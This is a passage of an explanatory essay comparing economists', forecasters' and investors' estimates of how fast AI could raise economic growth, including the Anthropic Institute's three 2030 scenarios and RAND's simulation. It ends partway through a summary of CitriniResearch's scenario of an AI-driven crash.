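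When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling because making the automated tasks cheaper adds less and less to the total. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 99% fall in price cuts their share of spending from 30% to about 4%. Making them free after that would raise output by only another 9%. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who showed that sectors with slow productivity growth, such as education and health care, take up a growing share of the economy.

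The gains in the table are one-off increases, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. Doubling output over 15 years adds just under 5 percentage points to annual growth, while doubling it over four years adds about 19. A bottleneck therefore guarantees slow growth only if automation is also gradual.

The arithmetic also assumes that displaced workers can move to other work. If the 30 displaced workers stay idle, output doesn't rise at all with fixed proportions, and it rises only 1.4-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. The arithmetic leaves out capital too, and the eventual gain is larger if people invest some of the extra income in more machines.

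### Weak links in past and future growth

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". His main example is the computer. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

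Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports the essay's estimate that GDP would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of all inputs. In the simple arithmetic above, this gain corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2 with nobody moving to other work. At the same elasticity, output would rise to about 2.4 times its current level if all the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so 19% may be closer for the first few years, but it seems too pessimistic over decades.

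Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the quantitative case for weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They measure how much automation contributed to past growth in key sectors of the American economy, then use the same model to simulate the future. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their Princeton talk, attributes about half of that past growth to automation.

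National accounts don't record which tasks passed from people to machines in a given year, so Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks are, on average, the ones where labour costs are highest because people are relatively unproductive. They also assume an elasticity below 1. Under these assumptions, they find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The main benefit of automation comes from this difference. When ploughing passed from people with hoes to horses and then to tractors, its productivity began to grow at the faster rate of machines.

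Jones and Tonetti's projections for AI cover a wide range. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an early draft in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion may become detectable some time after 2100. That adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth through 2040. In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). (Moore's law is the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years.) So even this model can produce double-digit growth if machines improve fast enough at everything. Jones and Tonetti warn in the March 2026 draft that the numbers may change, and they published a newer version in November.

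The formula for free tasks shows why a growth explosion can take so long. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI makes another 1% of today's tasks free every year, with people moving to the remaining tasks, this adds about 2 percentage points to growth at first, 4 points after 50 years, when half the tasks are left, and 20 points after 90 years, when a tenth are left. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, which is why Jones says the vast majority of weak links have to be eliminated before growth speeds up.

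At five times that pace, though, automation adds 10 points immediately and 20 points after ten years. Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti largely on this point. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than they allow for. Evidence about past automation can't settle the matter, since it comes from a period when each machine could do only a narrow set of tasks. It does show that, through two centuries of major advances in machinery, people kept running short of something machines couldn't supply.

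### The five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, but stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They are replying to people such as Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and to an Anthropic researcher who advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. Even the Anthropic Institute has double-digit growth (15% a year) only in its extreme scenario.

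Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be at some date before thinking about growth rates. An economy must grow by 4.7% a year to double in 15 years, and by 16.6% a year to become ten times as large in that time. At 16.6% a year, it would be a hundred times as large after 30 years. If growth starts slowly, at 2% a year for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1% a year for the other ten.

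This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it works by making large numbers feel large. China grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades, which would have sounded absurd in 1978. (China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, so it isn't a precedent for a rich country.)

They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
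2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and don't shift their spending to things that depend on messy jobs, human relationships or scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology grows explosively as a result.

Automation is unlikely to be quick everywhere. Shenk gives the example of software that reads scans better than most radiologists. Before a hospital can use it, regulators have to approve it as a medical device, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and somebody has to accept liability for a missed tumour. Electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. AI may speed up its own adoption by doing some of the compliance work, but adoption will still have to wait for medical boards to meet.

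Investment matters because machines can replace workers only after someone pays to build them. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania in which automation leads to annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds. A forecaster who predicts the technology correctly could therefore still be wrong about growth by more than 9 percentage points.

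The condition about cyber incidents brings instability into the forecast. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. Somebody could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system long before AI can run a hospital. A 5% chance each year of permanently losing 10% of output, for example, would lower average growth by about half a percentage point.

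The five conditions are linked, so all of them holding is more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. If each had a 70% chance, for example, multiplying would give 17%. But AI that could do most research could probably also speed up automation elsewhere, and high expected profits would attract investment. The condition about research may not be necessary, since a large enough AI workforce could raise output very quickly with existing technology. Growth at that speed would still need chips, power stations and buyers.

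Moll has also bet on his view. In August 2026, he and Andrew Ho agreed to stake $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and Ho win unless American real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't qualify.

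At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. It may well put its chance higher than that, because it would collect its winnings in a world where most people are richer and extra money matters less. The bet is a poor test of the 4–5% baseline, because Moll would probably still win if growth reached 12% a year in 2031, far above that baseline.

### Ways around the bottleneck

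If AI and robots can do every task, there is no human bottleneck. In the formula, $1-s$ falls to zero and the ceiling disappears. Standard growth theory then often predicts explosive growth by default, as Epoch AI notes in its review of the arguments. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in the full paper behind this review, identify three drivers:

- AI labour can grow along with output, which brings back increasing returns to scale.
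- The AI workforce can expand very quickly.
- Automating many tasks within a short period raises output a lot in that period.

The second of these needs no technological progress. If an AI worker costs half as much to build as it produces in a year, an economy of such workers that invests 20% of its output adds 40% to its workforce every year, before allowing for wear and tear. Faster, Please! reports Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that growth passes 30% a year if an AI system can do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year and the economy invests at least 20% of its output. The $15,000 figure comes from very uncertain estimates of how much computation the human brain does.

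Growth might also be very fast before full automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, which uses the GATE model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI does about 50–70%. This is consistent with the table of one-off gains, where freeing 30% of tasks at an elasticity of 0.5 doubles output, because GATE automates those tasks within a few years. The GATE team describes the model's near-term default results as implausible, so they are better evidence of how partial automation could speed up growth than of when it would.

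A simulation by the research organisation RAND compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI can fully replace them. Full replacement adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6 points. Both figures are in single digits even though RAND treats full replacement as an upper bound, since that scenario assumes that developers have made advanced AI safe and deployed it successfully. The average is well above the median because some of the simulated futures have much larger gains.

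Physical work is probably the most important bottleneck in the near term. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu think AI may take over purely intellectual work. But they argue that intelligence and physical work are complements, so more intelligence helps with a given task up to a point and then stops helping. For example, a batter with unlimited intelligence still couldn't reach every ball, and pupils with perfect lesson plans still benefit from a teacher in the room.

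AI could design and control robots that do the physical work, which would remove the bottleneck that Körding and Marinescu describe. But Shenk noted in May 2026 that robots still struggled to fold laundry, and even if the software improves suddenly, somebody has to build the robots. The bottleneck objection is therefore much stronger about the next ten years than about the next fifty.

New goods could also get around a bottleneck. Email replaced most of the letters that postal workers used to carry, without making the workers any faster. Economists estimate elasticities from goods that people already buy, so the estimates may miss substitutes that don't exist yet. If AI invents many of those, the economy will behave as if its elasticity were higher. How far this can go depends on what people want, since somebody who wants a house by the sea or a human therapist may not accept a simulated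 one.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. Epoch AI thinks regulation might be strong enough to prevent it, but doubts that governments would resist the incentives to use AI. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls Erdil and Besiroglu's paper useful as a thought experiment but limited in method. That assessment seems fair, because even if no single objection is decisive, several together could still keep growth below 30%.

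### What economists and forecasters expect

Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues asked people to put numbers on these questions. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* dates their survey to between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*

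Karger, Tetlock and colleagues (2026) report that the median respondent in every group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The economists' median forecast was 2.5% even though 61% of them expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

The survey also asked about growth under three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by then. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

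| AI progress by 2030 | Median effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Slow | almost none |
| Moderate | 0.1 to 0.2 points a year |
| Rapid | growth of around 4% a year |

The economists' own median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were a little lower, at 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They also expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry group expected growth above 4%, according to Klement on Investing.

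Disagreement about AI itself explains only 5.2% of the variance in these forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Most of the disagreement is about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Some economists expected an ageing population, trade wars and political instability to offset part of the gains, and several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

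The economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario implies very strong bottlenecks or very slow adoption. Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.4% makes the economy about 31% larger after 25 years, and output per worker about 49% higher after allowing for the fall in participation. In the free-task calculation, that gain in output per worker would require AI to make 33% of tasks free if tasks are needed in fixed proportions, or 18% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. The forecast is therefore consistent with AI having taken over no more than a third of tasks by 2050, two decades after it became better than people at most of them. Demographic decline and political trouble could account for some of the gap, but the effect is still surprisingly small for the scenario the economists were asked to imagine.

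## The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030

Charles Jones emphasizes weak links, but he also co-wrote a model in which the American economy could be growing by 15% a year at the start of 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what three sets of assumptions about AI would mean for output, wages and jobs. It calls the scenarios modest, substantial and extreme, and assigns them no probabilities.

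The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026. It belongs to Anthropic, an AI company that sells the technology the paper is about, and some of the paper's inputs come from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Acemoglu and Moll, who both doubt that AI will bring very fast growth, were among the economists who commented on a draft. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, nobody asked the reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

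### From tasks to output

The model divides American workers into the 62% in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else, such as builders and electricians. AI directly affects only the cognitive occupations. The model treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

Three inputs determine how much AI raises productivity:

$$\text{rise in TFP} \approx 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

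Here $m$ is the share of workers' tasks that AI can affect, $d$ is how often people use it for those tasks, $a$ is the log productivity gain when they do, and 0.6 is the labour share. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it 40% of the time, and it makes that work 57% more productive (0.45 in logs), so TFP rises by about 3%. This is Acemoglu's method with different inputs. The modest scenario's inputs give 0.7%, almost exactly his ten-year total, although here the gain arrives by 2030.

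GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also makes capital more profitable, and people respond by building more of it.

Three more inputs determine what happens to workers. One is the share of AI's work that replaces a person rather than assisting one. About half of the use on Claude's website already looks like replacement, and so does about three-quarters of the use by programs that call Claude directly. Another is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI takes over. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but from then until 2017 only about half as many tasks appeared as were automated. The modest scenario continues the pattern from 1987 to 2017, while in the extreme scenario, no new tasks appear.

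The last of the three is the difficulty of changing occupation. By the paper's estimate, looking for work outside one's own occupational group is normally 17% as effective as looking within it. The other scenarios lower this to 8% and 4%, because switching is harder when thousands of others are trying to do the same.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | | |
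| Workers' tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces people | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of search outside own group | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
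| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of those, or about 1.4% of workers' tasks. That share would have to triple by January 2030 to reach the modest scenario's 4%, and grow 21-fold to reach the extreme scenario's 30%. The starting figure is probably too low, since it comes from data for late 2025 and gives half weight to work in which AI only assists. Even if it were doubled, the extreme scenario would still require more than a tenfold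 increase.

The scenarios' GDP figures barely differ before 2028. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the economists still think the next year or two could show which scenario is unfolding. If so, the evidence will have to come from the scenarios' inputs, such as how often firms use AI, rather than from GDP.

### The capital the extreme scenario needs

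In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity is 13% higher than without AI, which accounts for less than half of the 32% gain. Most of the rest comes from having 56% more capital.

In the model, capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, and GDP without AI would be about $33.5 trillion in 2030. So 56% more capital means roughly $66 trillion of extra computers, buildings and power stations. Building this over the three and a half years from mid-2026 would require about $19 trillion a year, more than half of US GDP. Even the substantial scenario would require about $4.6 trillion a year.

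Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a more responsive supply of capital than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that automated cognitive work mostly needs computers, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. When they make the supply of capital a third as responsive, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher instead of 32%, and even this smaller gain takes about $11 trillion of extra investment a year. Some reviewers felt that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The investment it needs is a good reason to agree, at least for a date as early as 2030.

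### Why workers' total income hardly changes

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of workers' tasks and replaces people in nine-tenths of that work, so 27% of workers' tasks shift to AI. All the pay for those tasks goes to the owners of capital, even if AI is only slightly cheaper than the workers. Workers used to receive 60% of national income, so this moves about 16 percentage points (27% of 60) to capital. Smaller effects partly cancel out, and the labour share ends up at 45%.

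Total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, because a 45% share of an economy that is 32% larger is worth about the same as 60% of the original one (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Capital income is 81% higher because there is 56% more capital and each unit earns about 16% more before depreciation.

Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower, and total pay in all other occupations is higher by nearly the same amount. Wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because demand for workers such as builders and nurses grows as the economy gets richer, and few laid-off office workers can move into those jobs quickly.

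Labour income ends up almost unchanged partly by coincidence. On the paper's figures for other supplies of capital, it would be about 17% lower with the less responsive supply and about 17% higher if unlimited capital were available at the usual return. Slow investment would therefore mean less growth, and would leave workers worse off than without AI.

How fast wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers suffer mainly through lower pay or lost jobs. The main results assume that half of the necessary adjustment happens within a year. If wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would be 42% below its no-AI path, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be 3% above that path, but unemployment would reach 24%.

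The economy gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose, so compensation is affordable in principle. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. No government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. (GDP also counts an extra dollar the same whether it goes to a billionaire or a laid-off clerk.)

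Compensating workers for lost income could be harder in a smaller boom. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's technology with the extreme scenario's disruption and a less responsive supply of capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of that gain.

### Why faster research adds so little by 2030

Korinek also co-wrote the model that reaches a singularity in six years, but in the Institute's extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

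AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. Research receives the same share of GDP with or without AI, so if GDP is 32% higher, the research budget is too. Growth in the stock of ideas rises from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, but the increase comes so late that it has little time to add up. Ideas also get harder to find, so even a permanently larger budget would add only about 10% to the stock of ideas, and this would take decades.

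In the Anthropic Institute's model, new ideas make people more productive but don't automate anything. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that repeatedly improves itself, so the model assumes the results of that feedback loop instead of calculating them. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, let AI join the research workforce and let discoveries improve the AI. Korinek and colleagues say their research effect is likely a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

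### What the model leaves out

The model's acknowledged omissions are catastrophic risks, political economy, business cycles and financial disruption. It also includes no demand shortages or rapid progress in robotics.

A shortage of demand would probably lower GDP and raise unemployment. If laid-off workers spend less, firms sell less and lay off more people. As Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, GDP in the model depends on what the economy can produce and not on whether anyone can afford to buy it. In the extreme scenario, though, cognitive workers lose about $4 trillion a year in pay while investors spend an extra $19 trillion a year on building. Demand would be more than sufficient while the building continued, but could fall short when it stopped.

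A financial crash could stop investment in new capital, so it would lower GDP most in the extreme scenario, which depends most on that investment. An ordinary recession would reduce GDP with or without AI, so it might not change the percentage gains from AI much, but it would raise unemployment in every scenario.

Politics would probably slow both growth and job losses. A government facing 18% unemployment among managers, professionals and office staff would be under great pressure to restrict the use of AI. But competition with other countries could lead governments to subsidise it.

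The risk of catastrophe is probably greatest in the extreme scenario because that scenario relies on self-improving AI. For example, a 10% chance of a disaster that cut GDP to half its no-AI level would lower the average gain from 32% to 24%.

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics. Better robots would raise GDP, but they would also compete with the builders and electricians whose wages rise by a third in the extreme scenario. The model also understates individual losses because, in it, anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the new occupation's full wage. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10% to 20% of their pay.

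On balance, these omissions probably make the extreme scenario's GDP figure for 2030 too high. Robots and research could add a lot to GDP, but both take time, whereas a crash, a political backlash or a catastrophe could happen before then.

### What 10,980 Americans expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for the paper. It asked them what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will take to find a job in a new occupation.

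The median respondent expects AI to match a skilled professional at six of eight listed tasks by 2030. The median answers to the other questions are that people will use AI for 40% of what it can do, that AI will cut the time for a suitable task by about a third, and that finding work in a new occupation will take about eight months. Korinek and colleagues ran the model on each person's answers. The median result is GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, which is close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the gain in GDP ranges from 3% to 19%.

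The GDP figures are what the model implies for the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The survey didn't ask anyone to forecast growth, although NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) reported that the average respondent "projects" a significant boost to growth.

The list of tasks may also exaggerate what people expect. When the survey asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI will be able to do tasks taking up 27% of their hours, but their answers about the listed tasks imply 71%. If 27% is closer to what they believe, AI would be able to affect only about 17% of all workers' tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

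### How the extreme scenario became a $44 trillion headline

On 17 October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. Financial Express quotes him as saying that an internal model "suggests that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030" if AI spreads through the economy in the coming year. The $44 trillion figure is the extreme scenario's result in dollars. The modest and substantial scenarios give $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion.

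Clark described the scenario as extreme and "singularity-esque", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. But the headline of The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* presented the figure as a forecast without that qualification, and the article said output could "nearly double". The increase would be about 44%, from $30.8 trillion. Ordinary growth without any AI would supply about $2.8 trillion of that increase.

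Clark's condition is also weaker than the scenario's. Besides AI spreading quickly, the scenario requires AI to more than double productivity wherever people use it, to work mostly without people and to create no new tasks for them.

Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) quotes Clark as saying that such growth would require new industries and inventions. In the model, however, the extra output needed to reach $44 trillion comes almost entirely from doing existing tasks more cheaply and from adding capital. Clark's claim may still be true of the real world.

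Clark has been more cautious at other times. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3–5% a year, and in September 2026 he told NPR that AI would enter the economy more slowly than its capabilities improved. Both statements fit the substantial scenario better than the extreme one.

Combining the scenarios into a single forecast would require a probability for each. With illustrative weights of 50% for modest, 40% for substantial and 10% for extreme, average GDP in 2030 would be about $36 trillion. This average would leave out the "potentially great peril" that Clark warned of in the same lecture, because none of the three scenarios includes it.

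### RAND's tools and agents

The RAND simulation in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) runs to 2045, well beyond the 2030 scenarios. It compares two cases. In Tool World, AI assists people, and the number of people still limits growth. In Agent World, AI replaces people because it can do any job, including research, and developers can make more AI systems by adding computers. Sytsma ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

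Tool World grows on average only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy without such AI, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Agent World grows on average 4–6% a year, and by 2045 its GDP is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. The typical gap is much smaller, since the median growth difference would compound to a ratio of about 1.7 over 20 years. In some runs, though, Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude higher than Tool World's.

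The gap depends most on how many AI agents a given amount of computing power can run and on how much the economy invests in computers. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power. If AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage reaches 25 points or more by 2045. Research hardly matters in the Anthropic Institute's model but drives RAND's largest results, because RAND lets AI systems become researchers and gives them 20 years to have an effect.

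RAND's growth figures don't account for unsafe AI or a costly transition either. But Sytsma calculates that the omitted benefits of staying with tools, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on attitudes to risk. Someone who thinks agents would impose expected costs greater than that should prefer the slower-growing economy.

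## Investors' forecasts of a boom and of a crash

ARK Invest, an American fund manager, expects the world economy to be growing by about 7% a year by 2030. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7% in total. In February 2026 CitriniResearch, a small research firm, published a scenario in which AI improves as fast as optimists hope and this causes an economic crisis in the United States. All three accounts start with machines taking over work that people do now. They differ mainly over what happens to the people whose time this frees, and whether they still have money to spend.

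### 7% a year and 7% in total

ARK's figure is a yearly growth rate, while Goldman's is a single gain spread over ten years. The table compares the two over a decade, assuming that ARK's rate lasts the whole time and that growth without AI is 3% a year.

| | ARK Invest (2026) | Goldman Sachs (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "7%" | Output grows by 7% every year | Output ends up 7% higher than without AI |
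| Extra growth per year | 4 points | 0.7 points |
| Output after ten years (without AI = 100) | 146 | 107 |

At ARK's pace, the world would have Goldman's entire ten-year gain in less than two years.

### How ARK gets to 7% a year

The growth forecast in the latest edition of ARK's annual report, *Big Ideas 2026*, comes from Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist. In *The Great Acceleration*, Winton (2026) forecasts world growth of 7.3% in 2030, compared with the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund expects. In *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, a recorded talk on the same material, he makes the stronger claim that growth will average more than 7% over the second half of the decade.

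In his account, a new technology raises growth in four ways. Companies invest cash they had been holding, and the new equipment earns more than older investments did. Work that people did for themselves becomes a paid service, so it starts to count towards GDP. People also use some of the time they save to earn money.

His main example is a household robot. An average American homeowner pays $2,600 a year for cleaning and repairs, and does another $65,000 worth of housework that GDP leaves out. A humanoid robot would bring the amount GDP counts to about $62,000 a year:

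- $20,000 for the robot itself, spread over five years of use
- $3,600 to run it on jobs that the household used to pay other people to do
- $7,100 to run it on jobs that nobody used to do, such as tidying the sock drawer
- $31,000 that the homeowner earns by spending half of the freed time in paid work

Winton expects growth to rise from 2–3% a year to 5–6% if 80% of homeowners get a robot within five years. The arithmetic roughly holds, since about 72 million robots, each adding a net $59,000, would add 14% to American GDP, or 2.6 points a year for five years. But the boost would be only about 1.3 points if homeowners didn't do paid work in the hours the robots free up. Factories would also have to supply 14 million humanoid robots a year. Some of the growth would only be a change in what GDP counts, since most of the housework was already getting done.

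Winton also attributes 1.9 points of extra growth a year over the next decade to capital investment alone, which is a lot to expect from investment. If capital earns a third of output and is worth about 3.5 years of output, an extra dollar of capital adds about 9.5 cents of output a year. Adding 1.9 points to annual growth would then take extra investment of about 20% of output every year, or about 10% if the new equipment earned twice the usual return.

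The rest of the case is historical. Winton's chart shows growth rising in steps from 0.04% a year in prehistory to 3% in the modern era, with 7.3% as the next step. Roodman fitted a curve to the same acceleration, and neither is much use for predicting when the next step will come.

Winton gives no downside case for growth. In his forecast, companies in ARK's "innovation" category gain 35% in value each year until 2030 while other companies lose 4%, so the losers are investors who own the wrong shares. He calls missing out "a nightmare". ARK earns fees from funds that invest in such innovative companies, and in its press release for the report it promises to help investors "own what's next". In 2023, ARK predicted that the value of innovative companies would rise 40% a year and reach $200 trillion by 2030, according to Fortune (2023). By Winton's figures, it rose 20% a year between 2020 and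 2025.

His precedent is the railways, which made up more than 60% of the American stock market in the late 1800s. The railway boom also led to the Panic of 1873, when a bank that had financed railways failed and many railway companies went bankrupt. The precedent therefore supports expecting a crash as much as a boom.

### How Goldman Sachs gets to 7% in total

Goldman's estimate starts with individual jobs, as Acemoglu's does. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues published it in March 2023 as *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used a database of more than 900 occupations and judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Level 4 includes reviewing a budget, while ruling on a complicated motion in court is level 6. They left out jobs done mostly outdoors or by hand. They estimated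 that AI could do about a quarter of American work and 18% of work worldwide.

They assumed that AI would replace workers only in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks, which meant 7% of American workers. Another 63% would keep their jobs and get more done. Most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. Labour productivity would then grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, starting when about half of businesses had adopted AI. Electric motors and personal computers each brought a boost of about the same size, around 20 years after they were invented.

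| Assumption | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| AI can do only much easier tasks | 0.3 points |
| Adoption takes 30 years | 0.5 points |
| AI displaces nobody | 1.2 points |
| Baseline | 1.5 points |
| AI displaces many more workers | 2.4 points |
| AI can do much harder tasks | 2.9 points |

Most of the baseline gain comes from people who keep their jobs, since the gain falls only to 1.2 points if AI displaces nobody. In the downside cases, AI helps less than expected, but it does not cause a recession in any case. More displacement raises growth because displaced workers find other jobs.

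The headline figure, a 7% rise in world GDP, is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Hatzius and colleagues estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by 1.4 percentage points a year across the countries they cover. Over ten years this compounds to about 15%, about twice the headline figure. They expect slower adoption in poorer countries, which could explain part of the difference.

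They considered all of this too uncertain to include in the bank's ordinary forecasts. Goldman Sachs added AI to those forecasts in October 2023. It expected AI to boost American growth by 0.1 percentage points in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034, which would bring total growth to 2.3% (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). For other rich countries, it expected an average boost of 0.3 points by 2034. The American boost forecast for 2034 was about a quarter of the one for which the bank's research is best known.

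Goldman's economists have since been cautious about the near term. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) put potential growth at 2.1% a year until 2029, with AI speeding it up in the early 2030s. Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025* reports that Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, thinks investment in AI has so far added little to American growth because most of the money goes on imported equipment, which adds to output in Taiwan. By September 2026, his estimate had risen to about 0.1 percentage points of American growth, according to Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026).

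Goldman also has a financial incentive to be optimistic. Its analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking, and *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023) discloses that the bank does business with companies its research covers. But the bias is probably small, because Hatzius has repeatedly told clients that AI adds less to growth today than they think.

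### From layoffs to a crash

CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) takes the form of a memo from June 2028. CitriniResearch developed the idea with Alap Shah and calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The crisis unfolds as follows:

1. From early 2026, companies use AI to replace office workers. Profit margins rise, and the S&P 500 index of American shares climbs to nearly 8,000 by October.
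2. Companies spend what they save on wages on more computing power, which lets them replace more workers.
3. Laid-off workers cut their spending, and the machines that replaced them don't buy holidays or houses. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) explains the memo's term for this, "Ghost GDP": output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches consumers.
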